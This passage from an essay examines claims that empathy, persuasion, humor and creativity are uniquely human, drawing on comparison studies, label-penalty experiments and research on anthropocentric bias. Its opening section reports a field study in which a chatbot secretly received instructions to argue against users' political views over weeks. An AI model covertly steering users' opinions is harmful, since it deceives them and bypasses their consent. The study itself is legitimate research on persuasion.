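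Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a better field test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and paid 3,160 US voters to use it regularly for whatever they liked. After four weeks, one group's chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

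The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects amount to shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, and the smaller shift could be chance.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whom the hidden instructions did reach. A passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas the hidden messages' effect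 had often had days or weeks to fade.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether people would have done better under the same conditions. Human campaigns also achieve little outside the laboratory. Velez and colleagues describe the hidden chatbot's effect as similar in size to the effect of campaign advertisements on voters' views of a candidate. The chatbot might have persuaded more people by arguing harder or more often, but users noticed even this restrained attempt. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

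## Does a matching score refute the claim?

A matching score refutes a claim of human uniqueness only if the test measures the ability the claim is about. Persuasion tests come closest to doing this. The experiments measured whether people changed their minds, which is most of what persuading someone means, so AI's lead over champion debaters refutes the claim that only people can argue that well in a typed conversation. Empathy ratings are a less direct measure because they record how empathetic a reply seems to a reader, while "empathy" can also refer to what the writer understands, feels or is willing to do.

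"Uniquely human" covers four claims, and scores can refute only two of them. A good result on the right task refutes the claim that no machine has the ability now, and therefore also the claim that no machine ever could.

Scores are much weaker evidence about feeling. An audience's laughter measures how funny a joke is, whether or not its writer was amused. But a sense of humor, which is on Turing's list, normally includes finding things funny, and ratings of a model's jokes don't measure whether the model does. Blind ratings also can't test whether people value something more when it comes from a person.

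Most of the argument has been about empathy, where the score and the construct are furthest apart.

### Are the contests rigged?

The Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett called these competitions "rigged against us humans" in The Guardian's *The dangers of AI* (2025). On this view, researchers ask people "to behave in machine-like ways", instead of asking machines to perform human tasks, and then announce that the machine won.

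*How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports a talk in which Crockett extended the criticism to computerized psychology experiments in general. Crockett called the tasks DEAD: decontextualized, engineered to allow only certain kinds of behavior, anonymized and disembodied. One example was a study of generosity in which participants get $10 and decide whether to share it with an anonymous stranger. This measures a "narrow sliver" of generosity, which researchers are tempted to treat as the whole.

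The two objections are not equally strong. One is that the format handicaps people, as it clearly did in the persuasion experiments, where AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared once the researchers held it to the debaters' length and pace. But the doctors on Reddit had chosen to answer strangers' questions before any researcher took an interest, so they were not acting out a lifeless imitation of their work. Doctors also write to their patients, and friends send condolences by text, so a model that gives better written support has beaten people at something they actually do.

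The charge fits other studies better. For one experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), five undergraduate research assistants each wrote 40 caring replies to people in 20 invented situations, and few people would still be at their best by the fortieth reply.

Comparing single written replies also misses some of AI's advantages. In APS Observer's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong mentions that a chatbot will answer at 2 a.m. and never gets tired, but neither advantage affects how raters judge two finished messages.

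In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025) blames the health system for making doctors work like machines. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and must follow set protocols, which he describes as forcing them "to play the bot game". If he is right, doctors face machine-like conditions in the clinic as well as in the experiment. A contest under those conditions may then represent how doctors perform in practice fairly well, but underestimate what they could do with more time.

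Crockett's other objection, that people judge a whole ability by a narrow task, is harder to answer. APS Observer credits Crockett with distinguishing thin from thick empathy. Thin empathy is roughly what the words of a reply can convey. Thick empathy also includes the time, attention and vulnerability that a person chooses to give someone, and the relationship this builds. In *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett describes lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and a comparison of written replies includes nothing like that experience.

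High ratings therefore refute the claim that only people can write comforting messages, but not the claim about thick empathy. Thick empathy, though, combines several things that machines might acquire separately. A chatbot can already remember earlier conversations, and a robot might one day bring someone soup. If thick empathy has to come from a vulnerable human being, machines are excluded by definition rather than by anything we could discover about them.

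A year before Crockett's article, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, Cameron and colleagues defended a different approach in *In praise of empathic AI*. They set aside whether AI's empathy is real and asked whether it helps the people who receive it. In their own informal tests, they reported, ChatGPT did not tire, avoid strangers or favor one ethnic or religious group. They also accepted that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and that unconditional sympathy could encourage harmful behavior.

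This approach gives a good reason to study thin empathy. If a message makes a lonely person feel understood, that matters, even if a friend could offer much more. But the person's relief can't establish that a machine has everything people mean by empathy, so Crockett is right about generalizing. Crockett is wrong, though, to call all the contests rigged.

### One word for several processes

The psychologist Mark Davis thinks "empathy" has become too broad to be useful in research. According to APS Observer, he and his coauthors describe two common mistakes: the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. A reader commits the jingle fallacy by concluding that a chatbot feels more for patients because its replies were described as "more empathetic."

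Davis and his coauthors would keep "empathy" only as an umbrella term and have researchers name the process they mean. Ratings of written replies bear on three of these processes to very different degrees:

| Process | Meaning | What the ratings can show |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Forming a picture of what another person thinks or feels | A little, since raters may mark down a reply that misreads the situation |
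| Vicarious affect | Having a similar emotion on seeing someone else's | Nothing |
| Sympathy or compassion | Concern for someone and a wish to relieve their suffering | Whether the reply expresses concern, but not whether the writer would act on it |

Raters may also disagree about what "empathy" means. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports little consensus among researchers or the public about what it is. When a study asks raters to score a reply's empathy from 1 to 5, some may judge warmth and others accuracy. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues found in *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* that the choice of definition also significantly changed how well programs handled empathy tasks.

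Definitions also help to decide whether a skeptic has raised the standard after AI met it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Objecting that AI can't feel therefore holds it to a stricter test than clinicians normally face. If a health service had trained its staff to the usual definition and added shared feeling to it only after chatbots did well, that would be the AI effect. But many psychologists included shared feeling in empathy years before ChatGPT existed, and they can fairly continue to do so.

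The missing parts may matter in one job and not in another. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes three medical uses of empathic AI that each need a different set of capabilities.

### If empathy requires feeling

Some skeptics, such as Perry (2023) in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, hold that feeling is the essential part of empathy. She has since said, in Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you*, that a chatbot can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to help, but that when it claims to share their pain, "it's just faking it".

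Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) argued that empathic AI faces obstacles in principle. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* later summarized their argument that AI can't mechanize emotional intelligence because emotions have biological roots and simulated emotion is strategic. The Good Men Project quotes Halpern as saying that the most clinically valuable empathy requires a doctor to "experience something when they listen to a patient".

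If empathy requires feeling, no reply can establish that a model has it, because a system without feelings could have written the same words. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise. Let $F$ mean that the writer feels something and $R$ be the reply:

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)}$$

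The last fraction compares how likely the reply is from a writer with feelings and from one without. A model trained on human writing would probably produce "I'm so sorry" in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the reply should barely change the odds. A moving reply is therefore no reason to think that a model has feelings, but the fact that training produced the reply doesn't prove that the model lacks them.

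Much the same is true of a condolence card from a person, since people also write them out of politeness. We assume people have feelings mainly because their bodies and brains are like ours, not because of what they write on cards.

This means that no behavioral test can refute the claim about feeling. The claim would remain true of a robot that comforted patients better than any nurse, by any measure, so it can't be used to predict what machines will be able to do. Topol's board needed such a prediction because it was planning the training of health workers for the next twenty years. A hospital also can't use the claim to work out which jobs will still need people.

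The claim may still be true, and it may matter for other reasons. In the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that "there's no one who cares about you" on the other side of the screen. Someone who wants to be cared about, not just to feel better, has reason to mind that even if the messages are excellent.

Skeptics can make their claim testable again by specifying what feeling does. Halpern's remark comes close to doing this. If feeling makes a doctor's empathy more clinically valuable, patients should do better with a doctor who feels something than with an equally articulate one who doesn't, or with a chatbot. Researchers could look for that difference in patients' health, and they might not find it.

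Howick's list of things that AI "will never replicate" mixes predictions of this kind with others. He writes that a bot can't notice distress in an embarrassed teenager's body language, hold a frightened child's hand so that the child feels safe, or sit in silence with a dying patient. A system with a camera could prove him wrong about the teenager. Whether a machine could make the child feel safe depends on robotics and on what reassures children. A machine that sits silently by a deathbed is easy to build, so his point there must be that having a person present is valuable. Howick offers no argument that any of these is permanently beyond AI.

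### Does it matter how the model does it?

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) explains the high ratings without assuming the model has empathy of its own. It compares them to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight.

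Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If each of $n$ guesses has a typical error of $s$, and the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a hundred people each make independent errors of about 10%, their average will be off by about 1%, but averaging does not reduce an error they all share.

Thornton thinks something similar happens when a model learns from the writing of many people comforting one another. The clumsy parts average out because they differ from writer to writer, which leaves the good parts that many of them share. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told APS Observer.

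Thornton's account fits the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most of the models' replies, since averaging might remove individual quirks and leave a template. But a model does not literally average replies. A model that only imitated the crowd would also pick up its habits, such as self-disclosure, which was common among Reddit commenters but absent from the models' first set of replies. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which probably explains much of the polish. Researchers could test Thornton's account by merging several people's replies into one and checking whether raters like it as much as a model's.

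Even if Thornton is entirely right, the model could still have the ability to write comforting replies. The average guess at the fair was accurate, and a farmer who needed the weight would have been sensible to use it. Dismissing an ability merely because its mechanism isn't human would be a bias.

The mechanism still matters for other questions. It makes the result less humiliating for people, because one writer is competing with a system built from the writing of millions. It also helps predict where models will fail. A model that synthesizes common responses should do worst with people whose needs are uncommon, and in *HEART* the leading models did lose their advantage when the distressed person was hostile to help.

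Thornton's second comparison is with placebos, treatments that make patients feel better without an active ingredient. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. But a placebo that beat a drug would cast doubt on the drug. Similarly, if readers feel more heard after a message written without feeling, then feeling, the supposed active ingredient, contributes little that they can detect in writing. However, the people in these experiments were often paid to console strangers and may not have felt much either.

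### Would people still choose a person?

Wenger and colleagues tested whether people want empathy from a person even when AI's is better written. Participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. The AI was GPT-4o.

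Across four studies, participants more often chose to receive empathy from a person than from an AI, but they gave the AI's replies higher ratings, including for making them feel heard. The third study used human replies selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders, and the fourth used participants' own experiences. The claim that people prefer empathy from a person therefore held up in these studies, despite the AI's higher ratings.

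Why they preferred people is less clear. Perry's explanation, quoted in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024), is that human empathy is limited and demanding, so giving it to someone signals that they are important, whereas AI's empathy "entails no emotional or time cost". Yet Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies. In Penn State's *Q&A*, Wenger cautions that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. They may also have inferred effort from the text and still cared about who had made it.

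The preference is not universal. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, most people who shared an experience had asked to talk with an AI. They faced a live conversation with a stranger, whereas Wenger and colleagues' participants only had to read a note. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents because they worried less about being judged. This might explain the difference.

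The preference may also weaken. Tagesson and Stenseke expect attitudes to soften as the technology improves. They cite an experiment in which people who believed an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic. This is evidence that attitudes can change, but also that what people are told about the software can make them feel cared for. Familiarity alone may not change attitudes, since Wenger's coauthor Daryl Cameron told Penn State that frequent AI users were no more willing to choose AI empathy.

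Cameron also said he might accept less skillful empathy from someone he knows well, such as a best friend. The human deck contained only replies from strangers, so participants never had that choice.

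## Which biases produced the claims?

People may call an ability uniquely human because they misread the evidence about machines, or because they want it to remain uniquely human. Researchers have found signs of both biases among people who test language models or rate the models' work. But no one has shown that a bias led any particular expert to make a specific claim.

### Failures that hide an ability

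Anthropocentric bias means denying a machine an ability because it differs from people or because it did badly on a test that suits only people. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026; first circulated in 2024) describes these two forms, starting with a double standard in how researchers interpret test scores. Psychologists don't treat an exam result as proof of what a student knows, because a student can pass by cheating or fail from nerves. With language models, researchers often suspect that a good score doesn't reflect real ability but accept a bad score at face value. Millière and Rathkopf think this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human abilities too readily.

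They call one form auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed a test for some reason other than lacking the ability. Their clearest case concerns grammar. In English a verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "The dogs that the neighbor near the vans feeds bark at night", "bark" agrees with "dogs" and "feeds" with "neighbor". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on difficult sentences of this kind, and the people did better.

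Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

A few examples seem more likely to explain a task than to teach the grammar behind it. Even if the examples taught the models something new, the training could also have taught the people something. The original comparison therefore can't show that people have a grammatical ability that models lack.

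A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf tried an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the user chooses. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few repetitions, the model rated "jars" as the more likely word, but after more repetitions it correctly rated "glow sticks" higher. Only the number of repetitions changed, so the first answer didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

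This kind of defense needs a limit, because someone who believes in a model can always blame its failures on an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. A dispute about analogies shows how hard this criterion is to apply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

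Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which models do badly unless they can run code. This is a good explanation because it predicts that a model that can run code should solve the shuffled puzzles. If such a model still failed, poor counting would not explain the failure.

Auxiliary oversight can explain some hasty verdicts on tested models, such as the early doubts about ChatGPT's humor, which Gorenz and Schwarz blamed on the prompts. It explains less about the older claims. The people Turing was answering had no language model to test, and he thought they were generalizing from the limited machines they knew. When 80,000 Hours wrote about negotiators in 2015, chatbots probably did lack the ability, so no prompt would have brought it out.

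### Methods that are not human

When a model does well, a critic can still dismiss the result because the model did not work the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and their example is again grammar. Language models write grammatical sentences, and the probabilities they assign to good and bad sentences largely match people's judgments. Yet many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny that models have real syntactic competence. They argue that competence requires internal knowledge of hierarchical rules, which build phrases inside other phrases, and that a model is only a statistical system that predicts the next word.

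Millière and Rathkopf answer that models do seem to represent hierarchical structure internally, even if they compute it differently than linguistic theories propose. Their source for this is a review by Millière himself. They also argue that if competence means having the architecture that linguists attribute to people, models lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The linguists have a stronger case if their subject is the human mind, because a machine that handles sentences in its own way doesn't refute a theory of how people do it. The mistake is to conclude that a machine can't handle sentences because it doesn't handle them as people do.

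How a model works can still be a good reason to doubt its ability. Millière and Rathkopf contrast two systems that add numbers. One looks up answers in an enormous table of memorized sums, so it fails on any sum not in the table. The other has learned a general method that no person uses. Only the second is competent at addition, because its method works on new sums.

Their argument applies to abilities defined by what a system can do. They exclude physical makeup from the definition because requiring a biological brain would settle the question before any test. But that doesn't answer Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write its sonnet out of emotion. It is reasonable, and not chauvinistic, to ask whether feelings depend on biology.

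### An idealized picture of people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) describes a related bias he calls anthropofabulation, which combines a human-centered definition of an ability with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition. People think of themselves as rational, aware of their own motives and independent of their surroundings, although much psychological research contradicts this.

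Buckner applies the idea to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. People would ordinarily count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But people need to see about ten to twelve images a second to perceive continuous motion, and at that rate ten minutes contains 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

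This way of counting favors the networks, since two views a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Even by this count, some programs train far more than people do. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, at least 2,000 times as many as its opponent Lee Sedol could have played in his life. Still, counting this way shows how much of their own learning people leave out when they compare themselves with machines.

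Buckner wrote mainly about networks that recognize images and play games, and he set language aside. But claims about empathy often rely on a similarly flattering picture of people, such as a doctor who holds a patient's hand or sits with the dying. The studies of written replies, however, also recorded physicians who seemed rushed and people who gave unrequested advice.

These failings don't refute the claim that empathy is uniquely human, because the claim holds even if only the best clinicians can comfort a patient in a way that no machine can. The idealized picture of clinicians does more harm when a hospital uses it to decide whether a machine should do a job, because most patients don't get the best clinician.

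### The same mistakes with animals

Buckner took these ideas from research on animals, where psychologists have argued about fair comparisons for over a century. In some studies that compared children with chimpanzees, humans ran all the tests, so only the children faced a member of their own species. Some children sat on a caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. In other studies, the children saw familiar objects and the chimpanzees saw artificial ones they had never seen before. Researchers now generally regard such differences as mistakes. Lampinen found the same flaw in the grammar test, where only the people had practiced.

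People can also define an ability too narrowly. Someone who assumes that a mental map has to come from sight will conclude that bats don't have one, although bats may build theirs from echoes.

The best-known failed claim of human uniqueness concerns toolmaking, which scientists once treated as a defining trait of humans. In 1960, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania strip leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Her mentor, the anthropologist Louis Leakey, responded that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine humans or accept chimpanzees as human. Researchers have since seen other animals make tools, including crows in New Caledonia.

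Not every claim of human uniqueness has failed. Buckner thinks grammar with nested structures is probably still unique to people among animals. The failure of the claim about tools is therefore a reason to check the other claims, but doesn't refute them.

The ability people choose as uniquely human also depends on what they compare themselves with. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford's business school, says in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) that people pointed to language, reason and logic when they compared themselves with animals. Computers are good at logic, so people need a different answer when they compare themselves with computers.

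### Two meanings of "AI effect"

In its older sense, the AI effect is AI researchers' complaint about how people redefine intelligence. A popular version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". The standard example is chess, which people once regarded as a sign of intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute force rather than understanding.

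Changing a definition after a machine succeeds is sometimes a sensible response to evidence. As Buckner points out, Deep Blue would have needed complete reprogramming to play any other game. Its victory was therefore good evidence that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than people had assumed.

Raising a standard only to keep machines out is harder to defend. Buckner gives the example of critics who deny that neural networks do any "real" learning, on the grounds that a real learner must be able to justify what it has learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student does in a proof. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. Evaluators can check a new definition by asking whether it excludes people who plainly have the ability.

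In a 2023 paper with five studies and 5,111 participants, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin gave "AI effect" its newer meaning, a change in what people consider essential to being human. They first listed ten attributes they thought AI shared with humans, such as using logic, using language and remembering, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, having relationships, feeling love and having a sense of humor. The 200 people they then surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctively human ones.

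Simmons describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In later studies, Santoro and Monin tested other explanations, including that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

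People who had read about AI did not downgrade the attributes it shares with humans, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. They considered logic just as essential to being human as people who had not read about AI did. This differs from the older AI effect, in which people stop valuing an ability because a machine has acquired it.

Santoro and Monin suspected that AI threatens people's sense of being special. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. Their explanation fits the results, but so does a simpler one. An article about AI may just remind readers how people differ from machines, and they may then give those differences more weight without feeling threatened.

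Also, the participants were judging which attributes are essential to being human, not predicting what machines would do, so no fact about machines could make their answers wrong. A person can decide that relationships matter more than logic and still predict AI's abilities accurately.

The effect may also have changed. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether regular users still find advances in AI threatening. People also don't always respond to AI by setting humans apart. *AI induced dehumanization* describes an opposite reaction, in which AI that seems humanlike leads people to see other people as less human. That reaction weakened when the AI had abilities no human could have, or when people thought it had only cognitive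 abilities.

### The same words under a different label

The label penalty is the drop in ratings when people believe that an AI made a piece of work. Researchers measure it by showing the same work to different people and varying only what they say about its source, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the replies labeled as human more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that an AI had helped with a reply labeled as human, and this suspicion also lowered their ratings. The effect of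 the label persisted across language models, reply lengths and delays.

The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feelings and care, as one would expect if people are willing to believe that software understands them but not that it feels for them.

The penalty for being labeled as AI can offset AI's advantage in wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes an experiment in which people received replies written by a person or an AI and labeled, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. They generally felt more heard by the AI's replies, but less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both.

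Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much smaller penalty. They used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a breakup, half by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, the analysis included 641 people, who each rated five texts under a human label, an AI label or no label. These are the average ratings for overall quality, from 1 to 5:

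| Who wrote the advice | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

GPT-4's advice was rated 0.22 points lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human. That is a standardized difference of about 0.23, so a random rating under the human label would be higher than a random rating under the AI label about 56% of the time. The overall effect of the labels did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Even with accurate labels, GPT-4's advice was rated higher than people's (3.91 versus 3.64).

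The ratings given without a label are close to those given under the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowers ratings more than the human label raises them. But the groups may not be fully comparable, because the researchers removed 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions. That left 268 people in the AI group and only 155 in the group without a label.

Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice to someone else, while Rubin and colleagues' participants were writing about their own lives. People may care more about the source of comfort when they are the ones who need it. The texts could also explain part of the difference, because Festor and colleagues selected those that sounded most human.

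### Do people mark AI down to defend human creativity?

The best evidence that a belief in human uniqueness affects ratings comes from art. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, reported in *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023), people liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative.

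Millet and colleagues think that people downgrade AI art to protect a worldview that AI has shaken. Their results also fit a less emotional explanation: someone who believes that machines can't be creative would reasonably rate a machine's painting as less creative, even if that belief is wrong. Knowing that an image is AI-made also seems to change what people see. In a meta-analysis of nearly 200 effects, reported in PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, Alwin de Rooij found that this knowledge changed even the perception of color and brightness.

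*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, people read a poem or a piece of prose by ChatGPT and were told either that a person or that an AI had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

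The researchers tried to change the penalty by varying the narrator's point of view and replacing human characters with animals, aliens or robots. They also gave the AI a name and a personality, and told some readers about its emotional abilities. None of this made a reliable difference. In one experiment, they used prizewinning stories by people instead of ChatGPT's writing, and the penalty still appeared. It was almost exactly as large when the label said that a person had written the story with AI's help.

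Two of the experiments, with 1,817 people in the final samples, test the motive that Millet and colleagues propose more directly. Raj and colleagues asked readers how authentic the writing seemed and how much AI threatened their identity. Differences in perceived authenticity, but not in identity threat, could account for the penalty. This is evidence against the idea that readers mark AI down to defend themselves, at least for fiction. It isn't conclusive, because people may not recognize or admit that they feel threatened, and readers who dislike a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

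The penalty is not universal even for fiction. *Know Your Author* found no reliable drop for short stories with an AI label. The label may also affect what people say more than what they do. In Martin Abel's experiment with 654 people, readers gave a short story worse ratings when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to finish it. That was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label had no detectable effect on their choice.

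The label seems to affect behavior in some situations. Milanova and Wang (*When AI Does the Work*, 2026) showed slogans for a public health campaign to 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Attributing the slogans to AI made the task feel less meaningful and affected how much effort people were willing to put in. Abel's readers, by contrast, wanted to find out how a story ended, which they could enjoy whoever had written it.

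### Good reasons to care about the source

Rating the same text differently because of its author can be irrational or reasonable, depending on what is being rated. A poem's author is irrelevant to how well it rhymes, but the author of a letter of sympathy may matter more than anything else to how much it means.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that people learn from someone's real empathy how close the two of them are and whether that person will be there in the future. A message conveys less of this if it took little effort, was automated, or was delegated to someone else. This could explain why people devalue even replies that they believe a person wrote and an AI edited.

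Suppose three of your ten acquaintances would help you in a crisis. After a death in your family, those three each spend an evening writing you a thoughtful letter, and so does one of the other seven. The chance that someone who sent a letter would help you in a crisis is therefore three in four. Now suppose that software can write an equally good letter in seconds and all ten people send one. The chance falls to three in ten, the same as before any letters arrived, so a letter is just as comforting but no longer helps you tell who your friends are.

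Some evidence suggests that people do pay attention to effort. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in experiments that varied the effort of the storyteller and of the responder.

This argument works well for friends and family, but less well for the experiments, where the supposed human was usually a stranger whom the participant would never meet again. A stranger's effort predicts almost nothing about future support. Participants may have carried over a habit that makes sense among friends. Effort also can't be the whole explanation, since Wenger and colleagues' participants credited the AI with more effort.

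Readers of fiction might care about the source for a different reason. A poem about grief could be valuable partly as testimony from someone who has grieved. If that were the main reason for the penalty, an AI label should hurt first-person writing more than third-person writing. Raj and colleagues tested this in two experiments and found no consistent difference.

Whether the label penalty is a bias therefore depends on the quality being rated. A rater who scores the same joke as less funny because of its label has let something irrelevant affect the score, but one who scores the same reply as less caring may think that a reply is caring only if its writer cares. Rubin and colleagues include caring in their definition of empathy, so their results could reflect a prejudice against AI, a reasonable view of what empathy is, or both.

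### From ordinary raters to experts

These experiments show that news about AI can change what people consider essential to being human, and that labels can change how they rate a piece of work. They don't show why experts said machines would never be empathetic or creative. The bias could explain those claims only if the experts shared it and it affected their predictions about machines as well as their tastes. Neither the label experiments nor Santoro and Monin's tested this.

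The experts' own writing is only weak evidence of which biases produced their claims. Frey and Osborne gave technical reasons for their forecast and later admitted that part of it had failed, so they don't seem to have been defending human specialness. Their newer point about meeting in person could be a retreat or a correct observation about software without a body. Topol's board may have wanted to believe its claim about empathy, trusted the source it cited, or generalized from the software of 2019, and the text is consistent with all three.

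Even proof that someone had a motive for making a claim would not show that the claim is false. A doctor who would hate to be replaced may still be right that patients want a human doctor.

Researchers could test the link directly by asking doctors, comedy writers and AI researchers to predict the results of specific upcoming comparisons, and measuring how strongly they believe the ability is uniquely human. If those with the strongest belief underestimated the machines most, even after accounting for knowledge of AI, the belief would probably be distorting their forecasts. To test for threat, the researchers could first have half of the experts read about a recent advance in AI, as Santoro and Monin did. News of an advance should raise expectations of machines, so if these experts expected less than the others, they would probably be reacting defensively.

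## How often have such claims failed, and how often have the opposite ones?

No one knows how often claims of human uniqueness fail, because no one appears to have kept a full list of them. People remember the famous failures, such as the claims about toolmaking and chess, and some famous cases where someone expected too much of machines. The closest thing to a proper record is a set of dated forecasts, mostly by AI researchers, which have tended to underestimate progress in text, code and mathematics and to overestimate it in robotics.

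### Why famous failures don't give a rate

People retell a claim when it fails. While it still holds, they have little reason to mention it, so a list drawn from memory contains too many failures. Suppose a share $f$ of all claims has failed, and people are $r$ times as likely to retell a failed claim as one that still stands. The share of failures among the claims we hear about is then

$$\frac{rf}{rf + (1 - f)}$$

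If one claim in five has failed and people retell failures ten times as often as claims that have held up, 71% of the claims we hear about will be failures. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest failure rate could make failure seem like the rule.

The wording of a claim also affects its record. Events can disprove a claim that machines will "never" do something, such as the Topol board's claim about empathy, but they can't confirm it, however sensible it is. Only a proof can do that, such as Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The claims about empathy and humor have no such proof. Events can never disprove the opposite claim, that a machine will do something "one day".

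Vague claims can't fail either. The 2026 Associated Press list includes empathy as a human advantage without naming a test, so no result would clearly count against that claim.

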